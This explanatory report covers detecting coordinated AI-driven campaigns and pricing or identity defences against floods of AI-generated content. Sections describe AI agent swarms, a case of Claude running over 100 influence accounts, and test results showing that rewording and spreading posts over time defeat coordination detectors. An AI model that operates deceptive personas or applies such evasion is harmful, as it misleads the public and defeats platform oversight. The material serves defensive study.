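As two accounts post more, the number of popular items they share by chance rises. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on Twitter data in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior integrating evidence from multiple indicators*. They repeatedly simulated what each pair would share if accounts kept their level of activity but picked items at random, with popular items more likely to be picked. The typical similarity was about 0.2 for two accounts that had each used ten hashtags and above 0.9 for two that had each used 500.

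In one example, two pairs of accounts both had a similarity of about 0.74. Chance alone would produce a similarity that high less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90% of the time for the more active pair. A fixed threshold would treat both pairs the same. If AI tools lead ordinary people to post much more, a detector that doesn't adjust for activity will raise more false alarms.

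Silva and colleagues used links, hashtags and reposts to test their correction on nine operations that Twitter had identified. The best version scored about 0.75 on average. The score is the chance that the detector ranks an account from the operation above an ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It was close to 1 for a Venezuelan operation but only 0.34 for an Iranian one, whose accounts looked less coordinated than ordinary ones. About half of the accounts in the operations had too little activity for the method to assess.

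Even a correct finding of coordination does not prove deception. Members of a trade union may all post the same link on the same morning because the union asked them to, and an openly partisan campaign may be highly coordinated without hiding anything. Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disinformation*, note that people can also act alike without any plan, for example when they react to the same news. They argue that investigators usually cannot verify intent directly and should combine evidence of misleading content, false identities, coordination and a lack of disclosure.

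### The argument about AI swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, first posted in June 2025, that AI will undermine this kind of detection. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep persistent individual identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt to people's reactions as they go, need little human oversight, and can work across several platforms.

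Human labour has limited what coordinated campaigns can do. Russia's Internet Research Agency employed people to run its accounts during the 2016 American election. On Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of what it posted, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. With AI, one operator could fake a consensus by running thousands of characters, each with its own history, slang and daily routine, and could keep testing which messages work. A detector that looks for shared wording or synchronised posting would find little.

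Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional and do not claim to have measured them. They propose that platforms monitor continuously for unlikely patterns of coordination, submit their detectors to public audits, and tell users about flagged accounts so that mistakes can be found. Because they expect attackers to imitate the statistical patterns of real grassroots movements, they see detection as a way to raise attackers' costs, not as a complete defence.

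### Tests with simulated campaigns

The argument assumes that AI agents with a common goal can avoid looking alike. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) found in a simulation that they don't do so by default. The simulated social network had 50 agents, all running on the same language model. Ten were operatives told to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, and 40 played ordinary users. The operatives worked under three conditions, each run three times.

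| | Operatives know only the goal | They also know their teammates | They also plan together regularly | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of their posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61 to 0.63 |
| Similarity of what they reposted | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Share of operatives' reposts that came from other operatives | 82% | 96% | 94% | not applicable |

The operatives were much more alike than the ordinary agents, even when they did not know who their teammates were. When they knew their teammates' names, they supported one another about as much as when they planned together. A detector based on similarity might well have caught them, although Orlando and colleagues did not test one. But nobody had told the operatives to avoid detection, and the instruction to promote one hashtag made some similarity almost inevitable. The simulation therefore shows how a swarm might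 behave when it does not try to hide.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested campaigns that did vary their behaviour. In their Telegram study, they added AI-written campaigns to real messages. Each campaign had 5 to 20 invented channels, and each channel imitated the style of a real one. Every day, a channel published ten ordinary posts as cover and either one or four posts promoting the campaign's claim. The scores below have the same meaning as the 0.75 for the Twitter operations.

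| What the detector looks for | Score when the campaign makes no effort to hide it | What the campaign changes | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | Every channel words the claim differently | 0.36 to 0.53 |
| Posting at the same time | 0.95 to 0.97 | Channels spread their posts over six hours | 0.42 to 0.54 |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 | Channels promote a vague claim once a day instead of four times | 0.87 to 0.94 |

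Although the last score looks high, the detector was of little practical use against the quieter campaigns. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one campaign channel. In the hardest case, catching eight of ten campaign channels meant also flagging about 17% of the genuine ones, or around 30 channels. The detector wrongly flagged 27% of the channels aligned with Iran, 2% of the Palestinian and Arab ones, and none of the eight Israeli ones. Channels that relay the same news sources were the most likely to look like a campaign.

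However, a campaign that tries to attract less attention by cutting each channel from four promotional posts a day to one needs four times as many channels to publish as much. The number of convincing accounts it can obtain then becomes its main constraint.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis then repeated the test in a simulation where AI agents played 100 real channels. Every detector failed, including the one based on meaning. The simulated ordinary channels all used one model and reacted to the same news, so by the detector's measure they were about 40 times as similar to each other as real channels are. Real users who rely on a few popular AI assistants could cause a milder version of this problem. Some ordinary channels also repeated the campaign's claim in their own words, and the detector flagged many of them as members, so a detector can mistake people persuaded by a campaign for participants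 in it.

The two researchers also cite BotSim, an earlier simulation of an AI-run botnet in which detectors trained on older data became less accurate. Like the other simulations, it shows what such a botnet could do but not how often anyone runs one.

### Tests with real accounts

*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, March 2026) examines how each Twitter account's behavior changes over time. The researchers wrote each account's history as a string of symbols, such as T for a tweet, r for a repost and p for a reply. In the version that worked best for finding coordinated accounts, they split the string at any pause of more than an hour and measured how much each segment differed from the previous one. They did the same for the kinds of content in each post, such as links or images. Ordinary people tended to change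 moderately between segments. Some bots hardly changed, while others changed abruptly, perhaps because their owners had given them a new purpose. Accounts in the same campaign tended to have similar patterns of change.

The researchers compared this method with three older ones on accounts from 32 real campaigns and a real botnet of 1,140 accounts. The botnet used ChatGPT to write posts, some promoting cryptocurrency scams. The scores combine the share of flagged accounts that were flagged correctly with the share of campaign accounts found, and a perfect score is 1.

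| Method | Average for 32 campaigns | ChatGPT botnet |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in an account's behaviour | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Similar posting times | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Shared hashtags | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Reposting the same posts | 0.53 | 0.99 |

Two of the older methods caught nearly all of the ChatGPT botnet. Its posts were newly written, but its accounts reposted the same material and were active at different hours from the human users in the comparison. This is good evidence that AI-written text alone does not hide a botnet, but weaker evidence about a well-run swarm, because this botnet was careless. Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer discovered it in 2023 because some accounts had posted ChatGPT's refusals by mistake.

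The 0.88 was also measured under favourable conditions. For each campaign, the software was trained on accounts already known to belong to it, which a platform facing a new campaign would not have. The samples also contained equal numbers of campaign and ordinary accounts. The published figures imply that the method wrongly flagged roughly 11% of the ordinary accounts. If only 1 account in 100 belonged to a campaign, about 93% of the flagged accounts would be ordinary ones.

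Known operations range from crude copying to something close to a swarm. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Russian Pravda network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. They suspect that the articles are really meant for the software that collects text for training AI models. Such copying is easy to detect, but the network's operators may not need to hide it from human readers.

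In April 2025, Anthropic, the company behind Claude, described an operation that was much closer to a swarm. A business that sold political influence had used Claude to run more than 100 accounts on Facebook and X. Claude wrote comments in each account's voice and chose whether the account should like, share, comment on or ignore particular posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but none of their posts went viral. Anthropic could see the business's instructions to Claude, while Facebook and X could see only what the accounts did.

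### Mass-produced pages and videos

Search engines and video sites have a related problem with publishers who don't hide who they are but produce far more than users want. In March 2024 Google introduced a rule against "scaled content abuse", which it defines as generating many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings and not to help users, whether people or software made them. The pages are usually unoriginal and have little value. An earlier rule had focused on automatically generated text, but it had become hard to tell how much of a page was automated.

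Google's definition combines quantity, purpose and lack of value, but doesn't set a number of pages. A weather service with a page for each of 20,000 towns can comply if every page has a useful local forecast, while a site with 500 AI-written travel guides that reword one another may break the rule. Google's examples of abuse also include creating several websites to hide the scale of an operation.

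In July 2025, YouTube renamed its monetization policy on "repetitious content" to "inauthentic content" and clarified that it includes mass-produced videos. A channel that posts such videos can lose its share of advertising revenue, but the policy does not by itself remove them from the site. YouTube mainly considers whether the videos differ in substance or look as if they came from one template. Daily chess lessons, for example, can all use the same introduction if the lessons themselves are different. Like Google, YouTube allows creators to use AI.

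Neither rule treats a large output as sufficient proof of abuse, which protects honest publishers who produce a lot. But both require a reviewer to judge value or originality, and the reviewer may misjudge a plain but useful page that resembles thousands of others. Purpose is even harder to establish, since nearly every publisher wants to rank well in search results. A site owner who used AI to write 5,000 product descriptions may have wanted both to help customers and to attract them from Google, and a reviewer cannot tell from the number of pages which aim mattered more.

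## Charging, rationing and proof of work

When volume is no longer good evidence of intent, a platform or a court can try to restore a burden on each submission by charging money, requiring computing work, holding a deposit or limiting how many items one account may submit. None of these measures requires anyone to judge a sender's intent in advance. They discourage mass submissions by making them unprofitable, so their effect depends on how much the sender stands to gain.

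### What a flood has to earn

Someone who sends messages for profit will keep sending them as long as

success rate × value of each success > cost of each message

Czybik and colleagues reported that AI-personalised phishing emails cost $0.03 each and had a 10% click rate, so the sender breaks even if a click is worth $0.30. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, each of their hand-written emails would have cost $2.33, and a click would have to be worth about $9.60, even though the hand-written emails had a higher click rate. AI therefore makes it profitable to send personalised phishing emails to people whose clicks are worth between $0.30 and about $9.60.

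If a click is worth $50, each email brings in $5 on average, and postage would have to reach $4.97 to remove the profit. Ordinary advertising spam would become unprofitable at a much lower postage. Laurie and Clayton's *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004) puts the response rate to spam at about 0.003% and mentions fake medicines that sold for $59.95 and cost $2.50 to make. The table compares the two, using invented values for a click.

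| Message | Success rate | Value of a success | Average income per message | Postage that removes the profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement for fake medicine | 0.003% | $57.45 | 0.17 cents | less than 0.2 cents |
| Personalised phishing, low-value target | 10% | $1 | $0.10 | $0.07 |
| Personalised phishing, medium-value target | 10% | $10 | $1 | $0.97 |
| Personalised phishing, high-value target | 10% | $50 | $5 | $4.97 |

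The phishing rows probably overstate the postage needed. The $0.03 covers searching and writing but not delivery, and the 10% click rate assumes that no spam filter stops the emails. If a filter stopped nine emails in ten, the click rate would fall to 1% and postage of $0.47 would meet the $50 target. Combining a price with a filter therefore works better than using either alone.

Still, a flat price stops low-value bulk mail long before it stops targeted fraud. A one-cent stamp would put the medicine seller out of business and hardly affect the phisher. An honest shop would also pay $100 to send a newsletter to 10,000 subscribers. At $4.97 per email, the newsletter would cost $49,700, and a person who sends 20 emails a day would pay about $99 a day. The burden is heaviest for people with little money, whatever their intentions. In BU Today's *How to kill spam dead in its tracks*, the economist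 Marshall Van Alstyne discussed plans by Yahoo and AOL to charge bulk senders for direct access to inboxes. He expected less deceptive mail but more advertising from companies that could afford the charge.

### Paying with computing time

In 1992 Dwork and Naor, two computer scientists at IBM, proposed that senders spend computing time instead of money. Their paper, *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1993), called the required calculation a pricing function. It must be moderately hard to compute but easy to check, for example taking the sender ten seconds and the recipient a hundredth of a second. Doing many calculations together must also save almost no work, or bulk senders would do less work per message than other senders.

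Their simplest example uses square roots in modular arithmetic, where only the remainder after division by a fixed prime number matters. Suppose the prime is 23 and the puzzle is to find a number whose square leaves a remainder of 13. One answer is 6, because 6² = 36 and 36 − 23 = 13. Checking it takes one multiplication and one division. With a prime about 300 digits long, finding an answer takes roughly a thousand multiplications, but checking it still takes only one.

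The sender's program derives the puzzle from the message, the time and the recipient's address, so a solution for one recipient is useless for another. Dwork and Naor also planned to let recipients exempt friends and mailing lists. A bulk sender with a legitimate purpose could pay an authority to solve the puzzles using a shortcut known to the authority, which could pass the fee on to the recipients.

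Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard the puzzles would have to be. A spammer's computer cost about $1 a day to own and run, and they allowed another $1 a day for profit. Spammers had once charged advertisers as much as 0.1 cents an email. At that rate, a machine had to send 2,000 emails a day to bring in $2. To keep it below 2,000, each puzzle would have to take at least 43 seconds.

Spammers can also use other people's computers, leaving the owners to pay for the electricity. If spammers controlled a million infected machines, keeping spam to 1% of legitimate mail would mean limiting each machine to 250 emails a day, so each email would have to take nearly six minutes of computation.

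The average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, excluding mailing lists, but some honest users sent many more. Using records from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, Laurie and Clayton estimated that the puzzles would obstruct between 0.6% and 1.6% of customers when measured over a whole day. Measured by the hour, the share rose to between 5% and 13%, because many people switched on a computer and sent their mail in a short burst.

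These figures are for advertising spam. Deterring the phisher with the $50 targets would take proof of work costing $4.97 per email. At $1 per machine per day, that is almost five days of computing for each email, so no ordinary user could send mail.

One response is to require proof of work only from suspicious senders. In *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, Gardner-Stephen proposed using existing spam filters to decide which messages need it. This spares most honest people but depends on the filter's accuracy. The commercial filter that Czybik and colleagues tested missed all but one of their phishing emails, so the rest would have been delivered without proof of work.

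### Puzzles for web scrapers

Proof of work never became common in email, but it has returned as a barrier to scrapers, programs that copy websites in bulk, often for AI companies. The best-known version is Anubis, free software that website owners place in front of their sites. At the default setting, a visitor's browser must find a number that, when added to a given text, produces a checksum beginning with four zeros. This takes about 65,536 attempts on average.

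That is very little work for a data centre. In August 2025 the programmer Tavis Ormandy tested a small cloud computer that Google provides free. He reports in *Anubis* that it could make about two million attempts a second. He assumed there were 11,508 protected websites, one for each person who had bookmarked the project on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The free machine could solve a puzzle for every site in about six minutes. Each solution normally gives access for a week, so a scraper that copies 100,000 pages from a site in that time has to solve no more puzzles than a person who reads one page.

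Yet Anubis has kept out a lot of traffic. A programmer's blog, Ramblings of a Tampa engineer (2026), reports that Anubis issued about 468,000 challenges in roughly six hours and visitors solved 1,479 of them, or about 0.3%. On the forum page *Traffic management and bot protection for the OAPEN Library and DOAB*, the operator of two Finnish academic publishing sites says traffic was down 60% to 70% after a few months, with no reports of real visitors being blocked. Neither figure measures exactly how many bots were stopped, because one scraper may trigger thousands of challenges and some of the lost traffic may be readers who gave up without complaining.

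Anubis probably kept most scrapers out because they couldn't run its code, rather than because its puzzles cost too much to solve. Duke University Libraries' *Impact of bots* explains that Anubis asks a visitor's computer to run a small JavaScript program, which bots usually cannot do. A scraper's owner can fix that once and then solve the puzzles for almost nothing. Jonathan Corbet, who runs the Linux news site LWN, decided against such a system partly because he expected scraper operators to add code to solve the challenges if it got in their way. In August 2025, Andy (2025) pointed to news that some scrapers could now solve them, in a post to a mailing list for users of the Debian operating system.

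AI has made that adaptation easier. In July 2026 a programmer asked an AI model to read a discussion on a site that Anubis protected. *Who does Anubis actually stop?* (Zakaria, 2026) reports that the model wrote a tool that solves the puzzle directly or, failing that, opens a real browser. Zakaria estimates that a dedicated program solves the puzzle in about a thousandth of a second, while a person waits one to five seconds for the page. If people solved ten million puzzles a day and spent two seconds on each, they would lose about 230 years of time annually. He calls this a "regressive tax" because it falls hardest on people with slow phones and excludes those whose text browsers or screen readers do not run JavaScript.

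Raising the difficulty would worsen that problem, because each extra zero multiplies everyone's work by 16. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), a study of how websites detect AI agents, and Anubis's documentation both say that proof of work should complement stronger methods such as fingerprinting, which identifies a program by technical details of its connection and behaviour.

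### Deposits that honest senders get back

A fee costs a long-lost friend as much as a swindler, but a recipient can refund a deposit to the friend alone. *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) proposes an "attention bond", in which each recipient sets a price for messages from strangers and the sender must deposit that amount before the message arrives. After reading the message, the recipient either returns or keeps the deposit, and can exempt welcome senders from future deposits.

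The average cost to a sender is the deposit multiplied by the chance of losing it. Suppose the deposit is $1, and recipients keep the deposits of 5% of honest strangers and 90% of advertisers. An honest stranger then pays an average of 5 cents a message, and an advertiser pays 90 cents. This restores the difference in cost that Spence's theory requires, even though both can write the message for the same low cost.

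Loder and colleagues compared the bond with a flat fee in a model with two kinds of sender and recipients who want messages from one kind or from both. The bond usually does at least as well as the fee. A flat fee can improve matters only by driving out one kind of sender completely, which also deprives recipients who wanted its messages. The fee is worthwhile only if those messages would have done more harm to the recipients who didn't want them than good to those who did. With bonds, recipients can set different prices, so those who welcome a kind of message can ask less for it.

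The fee has the advantage when senders and recipients are all much alike, because recipients tend to ask for too much. Suppose the senders' gains from a message are spread evenly between nothing and $1, and reading one costs the recipient 20 cents on average. If recipients keep every deposit, the model gives these prices:

- best for society: 20 cents, the harm to the recipient;
- best for the recipient: half of ($1.00 + $0.20), or 60 cents.

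If the fee is 20 cents, senders send 80% of the messages they would have sent for free. At 60 cents they send only 40%, and half of the worthwhile messages go unsent. A public authority could set the fee at 20 cents, but it would need to know the senders' and recipients' typical gains and losses.

Recipients might also keep deposits from people they were glad to hear from. Loder and colleagues give several reasons to return the deposits: to show interest in a continuing exchange, to gain a reputation that attracts other good senders, to compete for senders who have limited time, and to avoid a cycle in which both sides keep charging each other.

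Deposits are weaker against phishing because a deceived recipient may return the deposit. If the 10% who clicked returned it and everyone else kept it, a $5 deposit would cost the phisher an average of $4.50 per email, less than the $4.97 profit. The deposit would have to exceed $5.52 to make the emails unprofitable. An honest stranger would expect to get that money back, but would need to have it up front.

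In the 2008 blog post *Attention Bonds*, the email expert John Levine objected that making senders post a deposit, or bond, would create new frauds. Swindlers could trick people into writing to them and keep the deposits, or set up a bank that confirmed bonds but never paid. Handling the payments would also be expensive. PayPal then processed about 500,000 payments a day, and Levine estimated that email bonds could require a thousand times as many even if only one message in a hundred involved one. A $2 deposit would be a large part of a week's spending money for someone at an internet café in Ghana or Nepal, who might not have a bank account. He also argued that if email had the reliable authentication that bonds need, there would be more direct ways to stop spam.

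### Limits on submissions

A cap lets each account submit the first few items for free and blocks the rest. Someone who can open more accounts effectively pays a price per item equal to the cost of an account divided by the number of items it can submit before the platform closes it.

In September 2023 Amazon limited authors on its self-publishing service to three new titles a day. That allows 1,095 books a year, so it affects hardly any human author, and Amazon offered exceptions. Amazon does not appear to have published figures on how uploads changed afterwards. If a second account costs $30 to set up and lasts a month, it can publish 90 books, so getting round the cap adds about 33 cents to the cost of each one. That would stop only people who expect to make less than 33 cents a book.

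By 20 February 2023, the science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld had received about 500 AI-generated stories that month, alongside about 700 others, and it stopped accepting submissions from anyone. It paid 12 cents a word, or $480 for a story of 4,000 words. If generating such a story costs one cent, submitting it is worthwhile when the chance of acceptance is above 1 in 48,000. The editor had banned hundreds of submitters, but a banned person could return under another name. Closing submissions entirely prevents this, but it also shuts out genuine writers. The magazine reopened the next month. According to Schneier on Security, it says that it can separate human stories from AI ones adequately, and nobody knows how long that will last.

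The research archive arXiv has made careless submissions risky. *Flooded Zones Part 1* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) quotes a rule that Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's computer science section, described in May 2026. If a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that its authors did not check an AI model's output, such as references to works that do not exist, arXiv bans them for a year. After that, a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference must accept their papers before arXiv will. arXiv had already introduced a peer-review requirement for computer science survey and opinion papers in October 2025.

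This rule resembles a deposit, except that authors risk losing access instead of money. It spares a productive author who checks every paper, and a ban hurts an author with a long career more than someone with a disposable account. A banned author might still submit through a colleague or under a new name. The rule also misses fabricated work without obvious mistakes. The same blog quotes a researcher who used an AI tool to write up, in 54 seconds, an experiment he had never performed. It also quotes arXiv's co-founder Paul Ginsparg, who says moderators often cannot recognise such papers even by skimming the full text. arXiv does not appear to have published how many bans it has issued.

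The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, instead stopped paying for reports of security flaws on 31 January 2026. Since 2019 they had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws, or about $1,150 each. During 2025 the share of reports that proved correct fell below 5%, partly because people were submitting plausible but false reports written with AI. Even a 1% chance of $1,150 is worth $11.50, far more than such a report costs to generate. People cannot get around this change by opening a second account, because no account can earn anything. But honest researchers lost their payment as well.

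By April, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, was describing fewer worthless reports but a large number of good ones, so the maintainers still had many to read. Ending the payments may explain part of the improvement, but AI models also became much better at finding real flaws in the same months.

Other projects restricted who may contribute. In January 2026 the company behind tldraw, a drawing program, began automatically closing code changes proposed by outsiders. The next month GitHub let every project restrict proposals to approved collaborators or turn them off entirely. People cannot get round such a rule by opening new accounts, because it excludes all unknown accounts, but it also shuts out newcomers who would have become valuable contributors.

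### Fees for lawsuits and records

Courts have charged for access for much longer. Opening a civil case in an American federal court costs $405, unless a judge waives the fee for someone who cannot afford it. The fee did not prevent the growth in self-represented cases that Shah and Levy found. The roughly 1,100 self-represented plaintiffs in Vermont in one year each wanted a decision on an immigration application, which was presumably worth far more than $405 to them. The fee also covers the whole case, so the Minnesota man who sued after his divorce paid nothing extra for his 50 additional filings, and the fee gave him no reason to write fewer.

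A higher fee can reduce the number of claims without increasing the proportion that are strong. In July 2013 the British government introduced fees for employment tribunals, which reached £1,200 for a worker who took an unfair-dismissal claim to a hearing. Claims fell by about two-thirds. If the fees had mainly discouraged weak claims, a larger share of the remaining ones should have succeeded, but a smaller share did. In 2017 the UK Supreme Court struck the fees down because they prevented access to justice.

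Requests for public records are even more sensitive to price, since the person asking often has nothing to gain financially. From 2003 to 2014, Ireland charged €15 for most requests under its freedom of information law. Its information commissioner found that requests for anything other than the applicant's own records fell by about 75% within a year of the charge's introduction. The charge probably discouraged many of the people the law was meant to serve, such as residents curious about a council decision, while companies looking for commercial information could easily afford it.

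British employment tribunals also have a closer parallel to the attention bond. A judge who thinks an argument has little reasonable prospect of success can order the party to deposit up to £1,000 to continue with it. The party normally gets the money back unless the argument fails for substantially the reasons the judge gave. The judge must consider what the party can afford, which makes the deposit fairer than a flat fee. However, the judge has to read the claim before ordering a deposit, so the procedure can discourage a weak claim without saving the time needed to identify it.

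## Identity, reputation and vouching

Amazon's limit of three new books a day restrains an author only if Amazon can recognise them under a second name. Someone who passes as 100 people gets 100 allowances. Computer scientists call this use of many identities by one actor a Sybil attack.

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft, proved how little a computer network can do about such attacks without a trusted authority to certify its members. A computer on the network sees only messages. Two strangers can convince it that they are different only by doing something that one of them could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at once. Douceur proved four limits on this kind of test:

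- An attacker with 500 times the computing power of the weakest member can pass as 500 members, because the puzzles must be easy enough for the weakest member to solve.
- If the network tests newcomers at different times, one attacker can pass as any number of them by reusing the same machine for each name.
- If the network accepts anyone whom a certain number of members vouch for, say three, then three dishonest members can bring in any number of invented ones. A single attacker with four times the weakest member's resources can do the same.
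- If members do not coordinate the times of their tests, even the weakest attacker can gain extra identities. In a network of 1,000 honest members that requires ten vouchers, the attacker can get 100.

Douceur concluded that no large network could realistically avoid all of these problems, so it needs an authority. But *The Sybil Attack* does not explain how an authority can stop people from registering twice. In practice, according to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, someone has to check manually or in person, which is expensive for a large system.

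### Phone numbers and email addresses

An email address is very weak evidence of a separate person, since anyone who owns a domain can create thousands of addresses on it. Most platforms therefore text a code to a phone number before they open an account. Sellers get around this with SIM farms, which use thousands of SIM cards to receive the codes and pass them to buyers.

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks what these sellers charge. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced the index, which covers more than 500 platforms and 197 countries. The index's researchers identified 17 sellers and ranked them by web traffic. From the top ten, they chose four or five that openly list prices and stock, and a program collects those figures every day. According to the index's *Methodology*, the average price gives more weight to sellers with more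 stock. If one seller offers 9,000 codes at 10 cents and another offers 1,000 at $1, the average is 19 cents.

The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives these averages for the year to July 2025:

| Country or platform | Price of one verification | Price of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $4,930 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $3,240 |
| United States | $0.26 | $260 |
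| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $100 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $80 |
| WhatsApp, worldwide | $1.02 | $1,020 |
| Telegram, worldwide | $0.89 | $890 |
| Amazon, worldwide | $0.12 | $120 |
| TikTok and LinkedIn, worldwide | $0.11 | $110 |
| X and Instagram, worldwide | $0.10 | $100 |

If an American account costs 26 cents and posts 50 times a day for ten days before the platform closes it, the account adds about a twentieth of a cent to the cost of each post. The cost may be higher because the codes do not always work. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and more than 90% of the time with another. If buyers have to pay for failures, a 21% success rate makes each working account cost almost five times the listed price.

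Much of that difference came from the type of phone number. Many platforms have learned to block the cheap virtual numbers that phone companies sell to businesses in bulk, but a number on a physical SIM card looks like any other customer's. Blocking virtual numbers also shuts out honest people who use one to keep their real number private. People who share a phone with their family may not be able to open a second account at all.

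Verifications cost more in Japan and Australia because SIM cards are expensive there and buyers must show photo identification. This does little to protect Facebook users in those countries, since someone can register an account in Russia and use it to post about another country's election. On Telegram and WhatsApp, however, contacts can see an account's phone number and therefore its country. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of an account rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, while the researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. They attribute the increases to political influence campaigns, which is plausible, although they can't tell from prices who bought the accounts.

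National laws can reduce the supply of verifications for sale. Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, and by September 2025 sellers had stopped offering Russian verifications. But sellers based in Russia still offered numbers from other countries. If a platform accepts numbers from every country, its protection depends on the price of a verification in the cheapest one.

### Official documents

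Banks and some platforms ask for a government document instead. The customer typically photographs a passport or driving licence and takes a selfie, and software compares the two faces. A criminal can generate both pictures with AI, or buy photographs of real people holding their passports. A "synthetic identity" is an invented person, usually built from a mix of real and false details. *Web fraud enters a new age* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that complete synthetic identities able to pass these checks sell for as little as $200.

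At $200, an invented identity costs about 770 times as much as an American phone verification. That is too expensive for someone who wants 10,000 accounts to praise a restaurant, since the identities would cost $2 million. But $200 is a small expense for someone who expects to borrow $5,000 in the invented person's name and disappear.

Document checks also exclude many honest people. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 850 million people have no official identification. Everyone else has to give a platform far more information than it needs to check whether they already have an account. In September 2026 IDScan, a company that checks identity documents, confirmed a breach after someone offered 170 million documents for sale (McConvey, 2026, *IDScan confirms breach after 170M identity documents put up for sale*). Stolen documents can help criminals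 pass other companies' checks.

### Proving that someone is one person

Adler and colleagues propose personhood credentials, which reveal less and are harder to fake. A personhood credential is a digital certificate that lets its holder prove to a website that they are a real person, without revealing which person. The proposal requires that each issuer give a person at most one credential, and that nobody be able to link the holder's activity on different websites, even if the issuer and the websites pool their records.

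A typical system would work as follows:

1. The issuer, which might be a government office, checks that the applicant is a real person who has not enrolled before. The check depends on something that happened offline, such as a visit in person or the issue of a passport.
2. The applicant's phone stores a secret number that the issuer has certified without seeing it.
3. When the person joins a website, the phone combines the secret with the website's name to produce a pseudonym. The same person always gets the same pseudonym on that website and an unrelated one everywhere else.
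4. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical demonstration that the pseudonym came from a valid credential. The proof does not reveal which credential.

The website can now allow one account per pseudonym. If it bans someone for spam, that person cannot return with the same credential. The system relies on AI being unable to appear in person or forge sound cryptography, so it does not need to detect AI-written text or judge anybody's behaviour.

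A single issuer would have great power over everyone who needs a credential, so the proposal favours having several. But if a website accepts credentials from five issuers, a determined person can open five accounts. Adler and colleagues accept this because five is still a small, fixed number. A website could also allow each person three accounts, so that people can keep their work and private lives apart.

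A credential that allows each person one account makes the number of accounts roughly match the number of people again. If 200 people with credentials complain about a landlord, a rival has not simply generated the complainants, although the rival might have paid some of them. A credential cannot stop people from lying, and a fraudster can still use the one account it allows.

### World ID and the price of a person

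World ID is the best-known large-scale attempt to build such a system. Tools for Humanity, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, runs it. A person visits an Orb, a metal sphere that photographs their face and irises, and receives a World ID if their irises are not already enrolled. For a long time, the project offered its own cryptocurrency to people who enrolled.

About 18 million people had enrolled in World ID by April 2026, according to Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV, AI agent management role with selfie biometrics*. That is roughly one person in 450 worldwide, so a website that required a World ID would turn away almost everyone. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) explains that people who download the app must still visit an Orb to prove they are human.

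An attacker who cannot fake an iris can pay a real person to enroll. In 2023 The Block, a cryptocurrency news site, relayed a report that people in China were buying iris scans from Cambodia and Africa for as little as $30. Worldcoin, as the project was then called, acknowledged "a few hundred instances". It told Gizmodo that the sellers had transferred World IDs, not the scans themselves, by enrolling at an Orb and letting the credential go to someone else's phone. The practice may have continued. Biometric Update's *Thailand shuts down World iris scanning operation, orders deletion of biometrics* quotes a Thai regulator who described a scheme to hire people to scan their irises in exchange for coins that others would use. *Sam Altman's Crypto Project Worldcoin In Hot Water* (Basu, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT alleged that a black market in verified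 accounts existed.

At $30 each, 1,000 credentials cost $30,000, compared with $260 for 1,000 American phone verifications. But a buyer can use each credential on many websites, just as one SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms. If 100 websites accepted World ID and each allowed one account, the price would fall to 30 cents an account.

The obvious defence is to check periodically that the original person still holds the credential. World's system for Zoom, which became generally available to businesses in October 2026, compares a live selfie, the video from the call and the Orb's image, a signed copy of which stays on the user's phone. Participants who match get a badge, according to *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes Before Your Next Zoom Call* (Torpey, 2026). One check keeps the badge on the Zoom account for 24 hours, and employers can extend that to 30 days. Until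 it expires, the badge apparently shows only that somebody passed an earlier check.

Repeated checks make it harder to sell a credential outright, but its owner can still rent it out. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", where people would pass the check and then hand their accounts to AI. If a website asks for a selfie once a week and the credential's owner charges 50 cents to take it, the account costs the attacker $26 a year. More frequent checks raise that price, but they also annoy honest users. Limiting the number of accounts per credential probably does more to make farms unprofitable.

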